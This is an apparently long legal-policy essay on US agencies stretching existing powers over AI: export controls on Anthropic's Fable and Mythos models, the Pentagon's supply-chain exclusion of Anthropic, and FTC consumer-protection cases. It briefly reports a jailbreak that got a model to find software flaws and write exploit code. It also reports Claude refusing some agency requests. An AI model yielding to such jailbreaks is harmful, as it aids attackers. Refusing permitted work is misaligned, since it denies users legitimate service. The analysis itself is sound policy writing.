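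The rule is much easier to apply to a laboratory, where the employer knows who works there and what each person can see, than to a public chatbot. If using Fable counted as receiving controlled technology, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of all users, even those in the United States, before letting them ask it a question. It would also have needed licences for many of its own staff.

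The deemed-export rule applies only when somebody "releases" technology or source code to a foreigner. The legality of most of the June order therefore depends on whether a person who uses a model receives any of the technology inside it.

### Whether a reply from a hosted model is an export

When a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable to summarise a contract, her request goes to a server in the United States, where the model writes a summary that is sent back to her. Anthropic has sent text to Canada, but the model has stayed in the United States. To require a licence for this, the department would have to show that the lawyer received something its rules control.

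The weights would be the easiest thing for the department to control. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. But the lawyer in Toronto never receives the weights. A control on them would affect foreign employees who work with them directly, possibly including researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak.

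The department therefore had to treat access itself as an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a post on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that this is "a considerable stretch". In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user does not see the model's weights or code.

The bureau's three opinions on cloud computing support the same conclusion. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)*, which discusses the 2014 opinion, gives the example of a foreigner running Adobe Photoshop on an American server. He can edit his photographs as if he had installed the program, but DeButts (2014), a lawyer who summarised the opinion, explains that this kind of access does not export the software to the user. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026, so Anthropic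 could reasonably have relied on them.

Those opinions leave the government some room. Nixon Peabody's *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011) noted that the first two covered only a limited range of situations. They also do not let a company send controlled information abroad just because it uses a cloud service. Fable, unlike Photoshop, gives technical advice, and a National Law Review article on the 2014 opinion warns that providing such advice, or technical data such as manuals, can still be an export of technology.

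Rozenshtein bases the best argument for the order on the regulations' definition of technology, which is information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If the bureau controls a tool for cyberattacks and Fable tells a foreigner how to build one, the answer itself could be an export. Anthropic has plainly released that answer, so the department would not need to argue that the user received the model.

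But this argument covers only some answers, and it does not cover a summary of a contract. Lutnick also put the licence requirement on the models without saying which controlled items their answers might help someone to make. To justify cutting off all foreigners, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not keep the dangerous answers from them, which was the point the two sides disputed.

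The government might also point to "distillation", in which a company asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers do this to its models. Answers in bulk can therefore pass on some of what makes a model valuable. The Harvard post responds by comparing the answers to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. An engineer can laboriously work back from object code to the source code, yet the bureau excludes object code from its rule on deemed exports. In any case, distillation would justify limits on bulk use rather than a ban on one lawyer's question.

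Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, makes a broader argument for the government, that export controls have always covered intangible technology and exist to govern dual-use capabilities like frontier models. The argument is persuasive about the law's purpose, but Congress gave the bureau power over exports and transfers, not over everything that might help a foreign army, and it had not passed the Remote Access Security Act.

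Even if access did count as an export, Anthropic might have had a defence. According to the Harvard post, the regulations exempt software that a company has already distributed widely. The exemption is an awkward fit for Fable because nobody outside Anthropic's control had a copy. But if the department argued that everyone who used Fable had received it, the department could not easily deny that Anthropic had distributed it widely.

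Experts disagreed about whether the order was legal. Rozenshtein, writing on 15 June before the text was public, called the authority "plausible". Three days later, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because earlier courts had treated published code as speech. Bullock's view looks more accurate now that the text is public. A court might have upheld a control on the weights, and perhaps one on specific instructions for hacking. It would probably have rejected the idea that Fable is exported when it summarises a contract. The order was therefore legal over-extension for most of the people it affected.

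Legion LegalTech, a start-up that had built its product on Fable and has staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), and asked the court to cancel the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, before the court had ruled, which probably left the judge little to decide.

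### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Officials feared that somebody would use Fable to break into computers. Amazon's researchers had got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

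Anthropic had an interest in this result, but some outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 security executives and experts urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). But Sacks said the jailbreak could make a "cyber weapon" operable.

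Officials had a better argument than Amazon's report. One told Axios that no other company's model had reached the standard set by Mythos. A small flaw in the safeguards of such a capable model deserves more concern than the same flaw in a weaker one, because the next person to get past them might get much more out of the model. Anthropic accepted that somebody would probably eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. No tester had found one in Fable, though, and the public evidence suggests the danger in June was modest.

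### What a nationality test does about hacking

Nationality would have been a bad test even if the danger had been great. The order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable but stopped a Danish hospital from using it to check its own systems. The letter's definition of a foreign person excluded companies incorporated in the United States, so a foreign spy might also have gained access through an American shell company. Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries, so the order mainly extended the block to people from friendly countries and foreigners living in the United States.

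R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls need physical checkpoints. An inspector can visit a warehouse and compare serial numbers, but a cloud account may provide little more than an email address and an IP address. Anthropic could have demanded passports from its customers, but it could not have done so by that evening.

Since Anthropic could not apply the test, the order worked as a product recall. As with Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937, the legal ground had little to do with the danger, but the product came off the market quickly. If Fable had been as dangerous as officials believed, the recall would have been a good result. As an export control, however, the order was practical over-extension, because Anthropic's repair had nothing to do with nationality. The new classifier blocks the same request whether it comes from Ohio or Beijing.

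The recall was also damaging. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software lost access to it for two weeks, though they were among those the government most wanted to protect. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", and cybersecurity experts feared that customers would turn to foreign competitors. The risk of the government withdrawing an American model without warning is harder to measure, but foreign companies choosing a supplier will have noticed it.

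### The powers the department did not use

The department could have put a new entry on its control list. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary category for emerging items, in which the bureau could publish the technical features that concern it. Such an entry would have applied equally to all developers, and they would have known where the limit was. The objection that using a model is not an export would still have applied.

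Sanctions law was another possibility. It covers many kinds of transactions besides exports, and the Treasury Department already uses it to restrict some cloud services for Russia. But it exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a chatbot's answers, and the Treasury has no close equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

The least drastic option was the voluntary process President Trump created by executive order on 2 June. It lets developers give the government a new model up to 30 days before release and agree on "trusted partners" for early access. Anthropic had already shown officials the model before release and worked with them to reduce the risks, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Officials could have kept negotiating over the classifier while Fable stayed online, though they believed persuasion had failed.

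None of these powers lets an official order an unsafe AI model off the American market. In its statement on the shutdown, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair, transparent, statutory process. Just Security pointed out that unless the government considered broader safety rules, the department might have no choice but to send private letters to single companies. This is the strongest defence of what Lutnick did. It is also close to Loevinger's joke, since the department held a power over exports and described a safety problem as an export.

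### Who wanted the order

The bureau does not seem to have initiated the order. Bessent and other senior officials pressed Anthropic, and a cabinet secretary signed the letter, so the order counts as directed use. When members of Congress asked Kessler in July whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assesses models. He also denied that the decision was "based on a phone call".

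The NSA may have had a larger role. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that it was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier version of Mythos, then added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. If the Post is right, the June order resembles the encryption controls of the 1990s, when the NSA also wanted another department to use its export powers. Loevinger's law does not quite describe this, because the NSA did not hold the power it wanted used.

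There is little sign of regulatory capture. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from the shutdown. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. The other five companies might have benefited, but Axios did not name them.

Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being excluded as a supplier. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

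### A voluntary process after June

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on the day that Lutnick partly restored Mythos. The official process was still voluntary, and in July a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer take part. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Mashaw had described this kind of "voluntary" licensing.

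The strength of Kessler's threat depends on a legal theory that no court has tested. Lutnick gave no sign of doubting that theory when he withdrew the order. He said the bureau had re-evaluated the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. But the bureau largely avoided relying on the theory in its November rule.

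## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic as a supply chain risk

Three months before the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get an export licence, the Pentagon had tried to cut the company off from military work. It did so with a power over purchasing. Congress has let the government exclude suppliers whose products an enemy might tamper with, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used this against an American company that would not change its contract terms. Two federal courts have ruled on whether he could, and they disagree. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War, which is why that name appears in the titles of the cases.)

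### Two laws against sabotage

Congress wrote the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010. It worried that military software and electronics came from all over the world, and that a hostile supplier could hide malicious code in them. The law lets the defense secretary keep a company out of contracts for "national security systems", such as those used for intelligence or to command troops. The exclusion must address the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. Pentagon instructions from 2012 described the culprits as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

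The government normally has to warn contractors and hear their side before it bars them. Section 3252 requires neither step, presumably because foreign saboteurs have no right to them, and relies on internal checks instead. The secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure would reasonably be enough. He must also tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, the Pentagon had never publicly designated any company under this law.

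The other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress passed it after a scare about Kaspersky, a Russian company whose antivirus software ran on federal computers. Any agency head can use it, and it covers a wider range of technology. The company normally gets notice and a chance to respond, but the agency can postpone both for urgent national security reasons. Challenges go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The Yale Journal on Regulation calls the law "rarely used".

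The two definitions of a supply chain risk are similar, but Section 4713 refers to "any person" where the older law refers to "an adversary", and its list of harmful acts ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert".

### From contract terms to exclusion

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed history. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers already allowed offensive hacking and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

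That autumn the two sides began discussing a new Pentagon platform, and officials asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made this a general policy by ordering that every AI contract include the words "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing law.

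Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not suggest that it was unsafe, but he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. that Friday to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would ban Claude by declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk. Alternatively, he might commandeer Claude under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

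Amodei publicly refused on Thursday. In a social media post on Friday afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, calling it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk and that nobody who did business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The Pentagon itself would keep using Claude for up to six months.

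The department prepared the paperwork afterwards. On Monday 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memorandum describing the danger. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, relying on both laws, and later that week the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "I think we are very close here". Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its brief that it did not receive the determination until 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

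### The California ruling

Anthropic had to sue twice, because only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under § 4713. The case about § 3252 went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, who temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August.

She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology in their posts. Michael had written that the risk grew partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet the restrictions had been in place for two years, and nobody had called the company untrustworthy until the argument became public.

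The ultimatum is some evidence against this finding. Hegseth said on 24 February that Anthropic could avoid the designation by accepting his terms, which suggests he cared more about the refusal than the criticism. But newspapers had already been covering the dispute for weeks, and a disagreement over terms does not explain why he tried to stop private companies from dealing with Anthropic at all.

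Lin also held that the government should have told Anthropic of its concerns and let it answer before attaching such a damaging label. Anthropic could then have corrected a mistake central to Michael's memorandum, which said the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In fact Anthropic has no access to a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government later dropped this argument and said instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do that, and that nobody had given a reason to think Anthropic would.

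She held that § 3252 covers covert sabotage, not "overt, public positions regarding contract terms". The Pentagon had also skipped the internal checks. There was no sign that officials had considered any less intrusive measure, and Hegseth did not discuss one in his letters to Congress. The Pentagon's own regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order to contractors. Anthropic lost only its claim that Trump had exceeded his own constitutional powers, along with some claims against particular agencies.

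Lin's reading of § 3252 is convincing because a vendor that tells its customer in advance which uses are prohibited is unlikely to be a saboteur.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under § 4713, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department "had ample support" for finding a risk that the law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

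CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) how the majority read the definition. Anthropic had argued that a list beginning with sabotage and malice covers only people with bad intentions. The majority instead read each verb individually and considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". It took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". A supplier that restricts how its model works can do both openly and for good reasons.

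Katsas also took the military danger seriously. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. He held that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, holding that Hegseth had acted because the company refused contract terms, not because of its speech, as reported in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

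Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She concluded from its wording and history that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She pointed out that, on the majority's reading, any contractor willing to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable is "not only a risk but a certainty".

Henderson has the stronger argument. If a law punished anyone who might "burgle, vandalise or otherwise enter" a house, few people would apply it to a dinner guest, even though a guest does enter. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had said what threats it had in mind. Still, "any person" and "manipulate" are broader than the words Congress chose in 2010, and the majority was entitled to give that some weight.

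The fear that a model would shut down does not fit the facts well either. Anthropic's two restrictions were promises in a contract, and the company had no technical means to enforce them on military systems. The government's best example was from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude refused some requests in 2025. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A model can refuse an order because of how its developer trained it. The Pentagon's tests before deployment are meant to catch such refusals, and the risk is a reason to test every company's models, not only Anthropic's.

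### Why the courts disagreed

The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. Katsas could not easily have applied his reading to § 3252, because a company that openly insists on its terms is not obviously "an adversary" who may "subvert" anything. Lin's case also included Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which were much harder to defend than the exclusion and made the designation look more like a punishment.

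The evidence probably matters less, since both courts relied largely on Michael's memorandum. But Lin also used technical statements from Anthropic that the government never rebutted, and Michael's "very close" email, which she treated as a sign that the official reasons were a pretext.

The retaliation claim is the easiest to compare because both courts applied the same First Amendment, so differences in statutory wording cannot explain why Lin saw a punishment for criticism and the majority saw a response to a refusal. The majority wrote that judges owe the Pentagon "more deference" when it assesses national security. Lin said that even "maximum deference" could not save a finding with no articulable basis. *Loper Bright* does not settle how much deference was due, because it concerns who interprets statutes, and here the judges were deciding how far to believe an official about a danger.

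The two courts also differed about urgency. On 18 August the D.C. Circuit had held that the Pentagon should have heard from Hesai, a lidar maker, before listing it as a Chinese military company, and Lin relied on that decision nine days later. In Anthropic's case, however, the D.C. Circuit accepted that the matter was too urgent for advance notice. This is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's plan to keep using Claude for six months, although removing it overnight might also have disrupted operations.

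The majority had shown its sympathies in April, when the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the judges did not want to make the military keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a war.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November. The government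 had also appealed against Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, the § 4713 exclusion stands, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, while Lin's ruling stops the government from enforcing Trump's ban at other agencies.

### Relying on a supplier, or leaving one

The government's best argument is that the military has to be able to rely on what it buys, and officers cannot stop in the middle of an operation to ask a software company's permission. Michael said this could happen, because Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. At the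 hearing in May, Katsas and Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier might be reason enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Anthropic answers that a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can stop buying. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company, and Hegseth had said he had many to choose from. Neither case was about whether the military had to keep using Claude. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it liked, and her orders left it free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

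The government can reply that Claude also reaches the Pentagon inside other companies' products. If a contractor's logistics software sends queries to Claude, an exclusion would remove Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain even where cancelling the Pentagon's own agreement with Anthropic would not. This is a good argument, though Lin noted that Michael had not mentioned it in his memorandum. The Pentagon could also have specified in its contracts which models contractors may use for its work.

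Anthropic has the stronger case overall, because both laws allow an exclusion only when no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The ultimatum also undermines the claim of danger, because Anthropic's signature on a new contract would not have protected against sabotage. If a signature was all Hegseth needed, the dispute was an ordinary commercial one.

### When buying becomes regulating

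The government is such a large customer that its choices about what to buy can work like rules. In 1964 Congress told the General Services Administration to set safety standards for the cars the government bought, and three years later these became the starting point for national standards covering every new car. Hegseth's "any lawful use" policy has some of the same effect, because any AI company that wants military business must give up its own restrictions on lawful uses. Hegseth could require this without the public consultation that a regulation might have required.

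Hegseth's order to contractors went much further. If the state with the lift inspectorate stops buying one company's lift software for its own offices, it is acting as a customer. If it then tells every builder who works for the state not to install that software anywhere, even in private flats, it is regulating lifts without a statute that allows it to. Lin made a similar distinction. Courts give the government more freedom to respond to what its employees and contractors say than to what the public says, but she held that this did not apply here, because Hegseth had used "sovereign power, not contractual power".

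Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year, but the company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 alone. More than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. Anthropic made the estimate for a lawsuit and assumed that the whole boycott would take effect. If the estimate is even roughly right, most of the loss would have come from customers other than the Pentagon.

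In court, the Justice Department described a much milder exclusion. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the department said contractors could keep using Claude for other customers. Under § 3252, they could also use it, on a general licence, as a tool for writing military software. An exclusion that narrow is close to ordinary purchasing. But companies had already read Hegseth's post, which he has never withdrawn.

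### Political pressure and the nearest tool

Hegseth, a cabinet secretary, ordered Anthropic's exclusion with the president's public support, so this was directed use rather than an initiative of the Pentagon's procurement staff. The record contains no supply chain concern about Anthropic before Hegseth's threat, and the risk assessment came after he had announced its conclusion. The exclusion was also legal over-extension under § 3252. Under § 4713 it is lawful for now, on a doubtful reading of the statute.

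In Loevinger's joke, having a tool leads someone to find uses for it, but Hegseth started with a company he wanted to overrule and then considered two tools that would have had opposite effects. If the power to exclude suppliers had shaped how he saw Anthropic, he probably would not have considered declaring it essential to national defence in the same meeting. Political pressure is the better explanation. An agency trying to expand its authority would want power over all AI companies. But EFF, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, points out that the administration has mostly tried to reduce AI regulation while repeatedly singling out Anthropic.

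Kaplan's version of the idea does apply, but only after Hegseth had picked his tool. Michael had to present a disagreement about terms as a threat of sabotage, so he wrote that Anthropic's restrictions would give the company an "operational veto" and that this met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. When the evidence did not support one kind of sabotage, the government's lawyers moved on to another. Meanwhile, other officials acted as if there were no such threat. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on an earlier version of Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

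Capture explains little here. A competitor did benefit, since OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Hegseth's post, but there is no evidence that OpenAI had asked for the exclusion. Much of the industry took Anthropic's side. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, lists briefs supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, four technology trade associations and 149 former judges. It lists one brief supporting the government.

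The D.C. Circuit's ruling may still make Loevinger's law more relevant. Unless the full court changes it, the head of any federal agency can treat a technology supplier's openly stated restrictions as a supply chain risk. Hegseth used this power only after a public quarrel, but later officials may turn to it sooner because they will already know that it works.

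## The Federal Trade Commission and its ban on unfair and deceptive practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, seldom has to fit AI into a statute about something else, as the FCC, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon each did. Section 5 of its governing statute, the FTC Act, bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business, which covers lies about a chatbot just as it covers lies about vitamins. The FTC's authority is less certain when nobody has lied and it objects to what an AI product can do.

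### Deception and unfairness

Congress created the FTC in 1914 and gave it power over unfair and deceptive practices in 1938. Legislators chose broad wording because dishonest sellers would soon have found a way around any list of forbidden tricks. The FTC's power covers most companies that sell to the public, with exemptions for banks, airlines and a few other businesses.

Under a 1983 FTC policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably about something "material", meaning something that affects what they choose or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. Mufarrige (2026), who runs the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, explained materiality with the example of a car in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*. Buyers need to know the full price, but not how the engine works.

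A practice can be unfair even if it deceives nobody. Under a test that Congress wrote into the statute in 1994, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid that harm, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Suppose a company sells home cameras that all have the same password, so strangers can watch the owners' bedrooms. If the company never promised security, it may not have deceived anybody. But the owners suffer substantial harm, they cannot inspect the software before buying, and giving each camera its own password would cost almost nothing.

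Although Section 5 is broad, the FTC's power to penalize violations is limited. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. It can order the company to stop, and it can seek fines if the company disobeys the order or has also broken a more specific rule.

### The 1978 proposal on children's advertising

In 1978 the FTC proposed banning television advertisements aimed at children too young to understand what an advertisement is, and restricting advertisements for sugary foods aimed at older children. Two advocacy groups had petitioned for limits the year before. FTC staff argued that it was unfair and deceptive to sell to people who could not tell they were being sold to. Food companies, toy makers, advertisers and broadcasters lobbied hard against the plan. *The Washington Post* wrote that it would turn the FTC into "a great national nanny", a phrase that Techdirt's *The FTC's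 National Nanny Returns* (2026) reuses for the agency's latest AI proposal.

Congress let the FTC's funding lapse briefly in 1980, then passed a law that barred the agency from restricting children's advertising as unfair. The FTC dropped its proposed restrictions in 1981. Its staff still believed that young children did not understand advertising, but could not find a workable rule because many of the programmes young children watched also had older viewers.

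The FTC had started this extension itself, and the tool fit badly for practical reasons that officials discovered only by using it. Congress stopped the extension, at least partly because the affected companies asked it to. The dispute also shaped the modern test for unfairness. In December 1980 the FTC promised legislators that it would focus on consumer injury, and in 1994 Congress wrote much of that promise into law.

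### Forty years of refunds

The FTC had more success, and for much longer, using a power to recover money that it turned out not to have. In 1973 Congress added Section 13(b) to the FTC Act, which lets the agency ask a court for an injunction against a company that is breaking the law or about to. The section does not mention money, but the FTC persuaded judges that a court able to issue an injunction could also make the company repay its customers. According to the FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the agency obtained the overwhelming majority of its refunds in fraud cases this way for forty years.

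*AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) ended the FTC's use of Section 13(b) to recover money. Scott Tucker's companies made short-term loans over the internet and renewed them automatically, so a customer who borrowed $300 and expected to repay $390 might pay $975. A court ordered Tucker and the companies to pay about $1.3 billion. The Supreme Court held unanimously that Section 13(b), which covers injunctions, did not authorize the payment. Congress had created a separate procedure for recovering money, with conditions that protect defendants, and the FTC could not use Section 13(b) to avoid those conditions.

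This was legal over-extension, but the tool suited the harm well, since fraud victims want their money back. The FTC stopped only when the Supreme Court forced it to, which supports Loevinger's law. Still, lower courts had agreed with the agency for most of those forty years, so officials had good reason to think it was legal. The FTC has since asked Congress to restore the power. In its April 2026 testimony, it accepted that the Court had read the statute correctly.

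### Misused data and companion chatbots

The loss of Section 13(b) refunds made it more attractive to order companies to delete data and the models built with it, a remedy that does not involve collecting money. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, which had promised to delete the pictures of people who closed their accounts on its photo-storage app but had kept them. Everalbum had also used customers' pictures to develop face-recognition software. The FTC made it delete the pictures and the models it had built with them. It reached a similar settlement in 2022 with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that collected data from children.

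Deleting the model makes sense when a company would otherwise profit from data it had no right to use. The remedy would be much harder to apply to a frontier model. A developer that misused one collection of photographs among billions of files might have to retrain a model that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, just to remove what the model learned from those photographs. The companies that accepted deletion did so in settlements, so courts have had little chance to decide when the remedy goes too far.

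The FTC has also applied its unfairness authority to an AI system that performed badly. In December 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Staff followed, searched or ejected people who had done nothing wrong. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for security for five years. The case fitted the three-part test because shoppers could not avoid face recognition they did not know about, and the FTC could point to particular people whom the mistakes had hurt.

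The agency has been more cautious with the companies that make general-purpose models. In March 2023 an advocacy group asked it to halt further commercial releases of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. The FTC instead sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for documents that summer. The demand covered, among other things, a leak of users' data and false statements the company's products made about real people. It has apparently never led to a case.

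In September 2025 the FTC opened a broader study of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. It asked Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI how they test for and monitor harmful effects. The FTC can demand answers for such a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The study was still under way in March 2026. An agency that could not resist using its powers would probably have sued first, although the FTC could still sue after asking questions.

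### False claims about AI

Most of the FTC's AI cases are about claims sellers make. In September 2024 it announced five cases as Operation AI Comply. Three involved schemes that promised easy income from online businesses, which FTC staff called "oldies but not-so-goodies", according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. A fourth was against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000.

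President Trump's appointees kept bringing cases like these. In April 2025 accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million over claims that its AI tool could make websites meet accessibility guidelines (Mondaq, *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Workado sold a detector that it said could recognise AI-written text with 98.3 per cent accuracy, but its own tests on non-academic writing had found 53.2 per cent, little better than chance. In May 2026 the FTC settled with a media company and two marketing firms that it alleged had falsely advertised an AI "Active Listening" service (*Wiley Consumer Protection Download*, June 2026).

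Section 5 suits these cases because officials need only compare the claim with the product, not understand a neural network. Free Press (2026), a media-policy group, observes that the FTC's earlier AI complaints concerned deceptive claims about using AI. Some cases had even less to do with the technology. Mufarrige counted a $17 million settlement with Cleo AI among the agency's AI actions, although the company's business was cash advances.

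The FTC's weakness is in recovering money for customers. It sued Air AI in August 2025 for telling small businesses that its "conversational AI" could replace their customer-service staff and earn them large profits. The 2026 settlement includes an $18 million judgment, but the operators will pay $50,000, less than 0.3 per cent of that, because they cannot afford the rest, CFO Dive reported. The settlement also bans them from selling business opportunities, so it may do more to protect future customers than to compensate past ones.

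### Rytr

The fifth case in the 2024 sweep was against Rytr, a small company that sold a package of more than 40 AI writing tools, including ones for essays, poems and song lyrics. One tool wrote customer reviews, and the FTC alleged that offering it was itself unlawful. In this case, unlike the other four, the FTC did not accuse the company of lying to its own customers.

Truth in Advertising (2024), a consumer group that supported the case, stressed that a customer could enter just a product's name and the tool would write a review with "specific, often material details" unrelated to anything the customer had written. For example, someone who entered the name of a dog shampoo might get a review saying it had cured their spaniel's itching, even if they didn't own a spaniel. According to Rytr's records, some customers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews.

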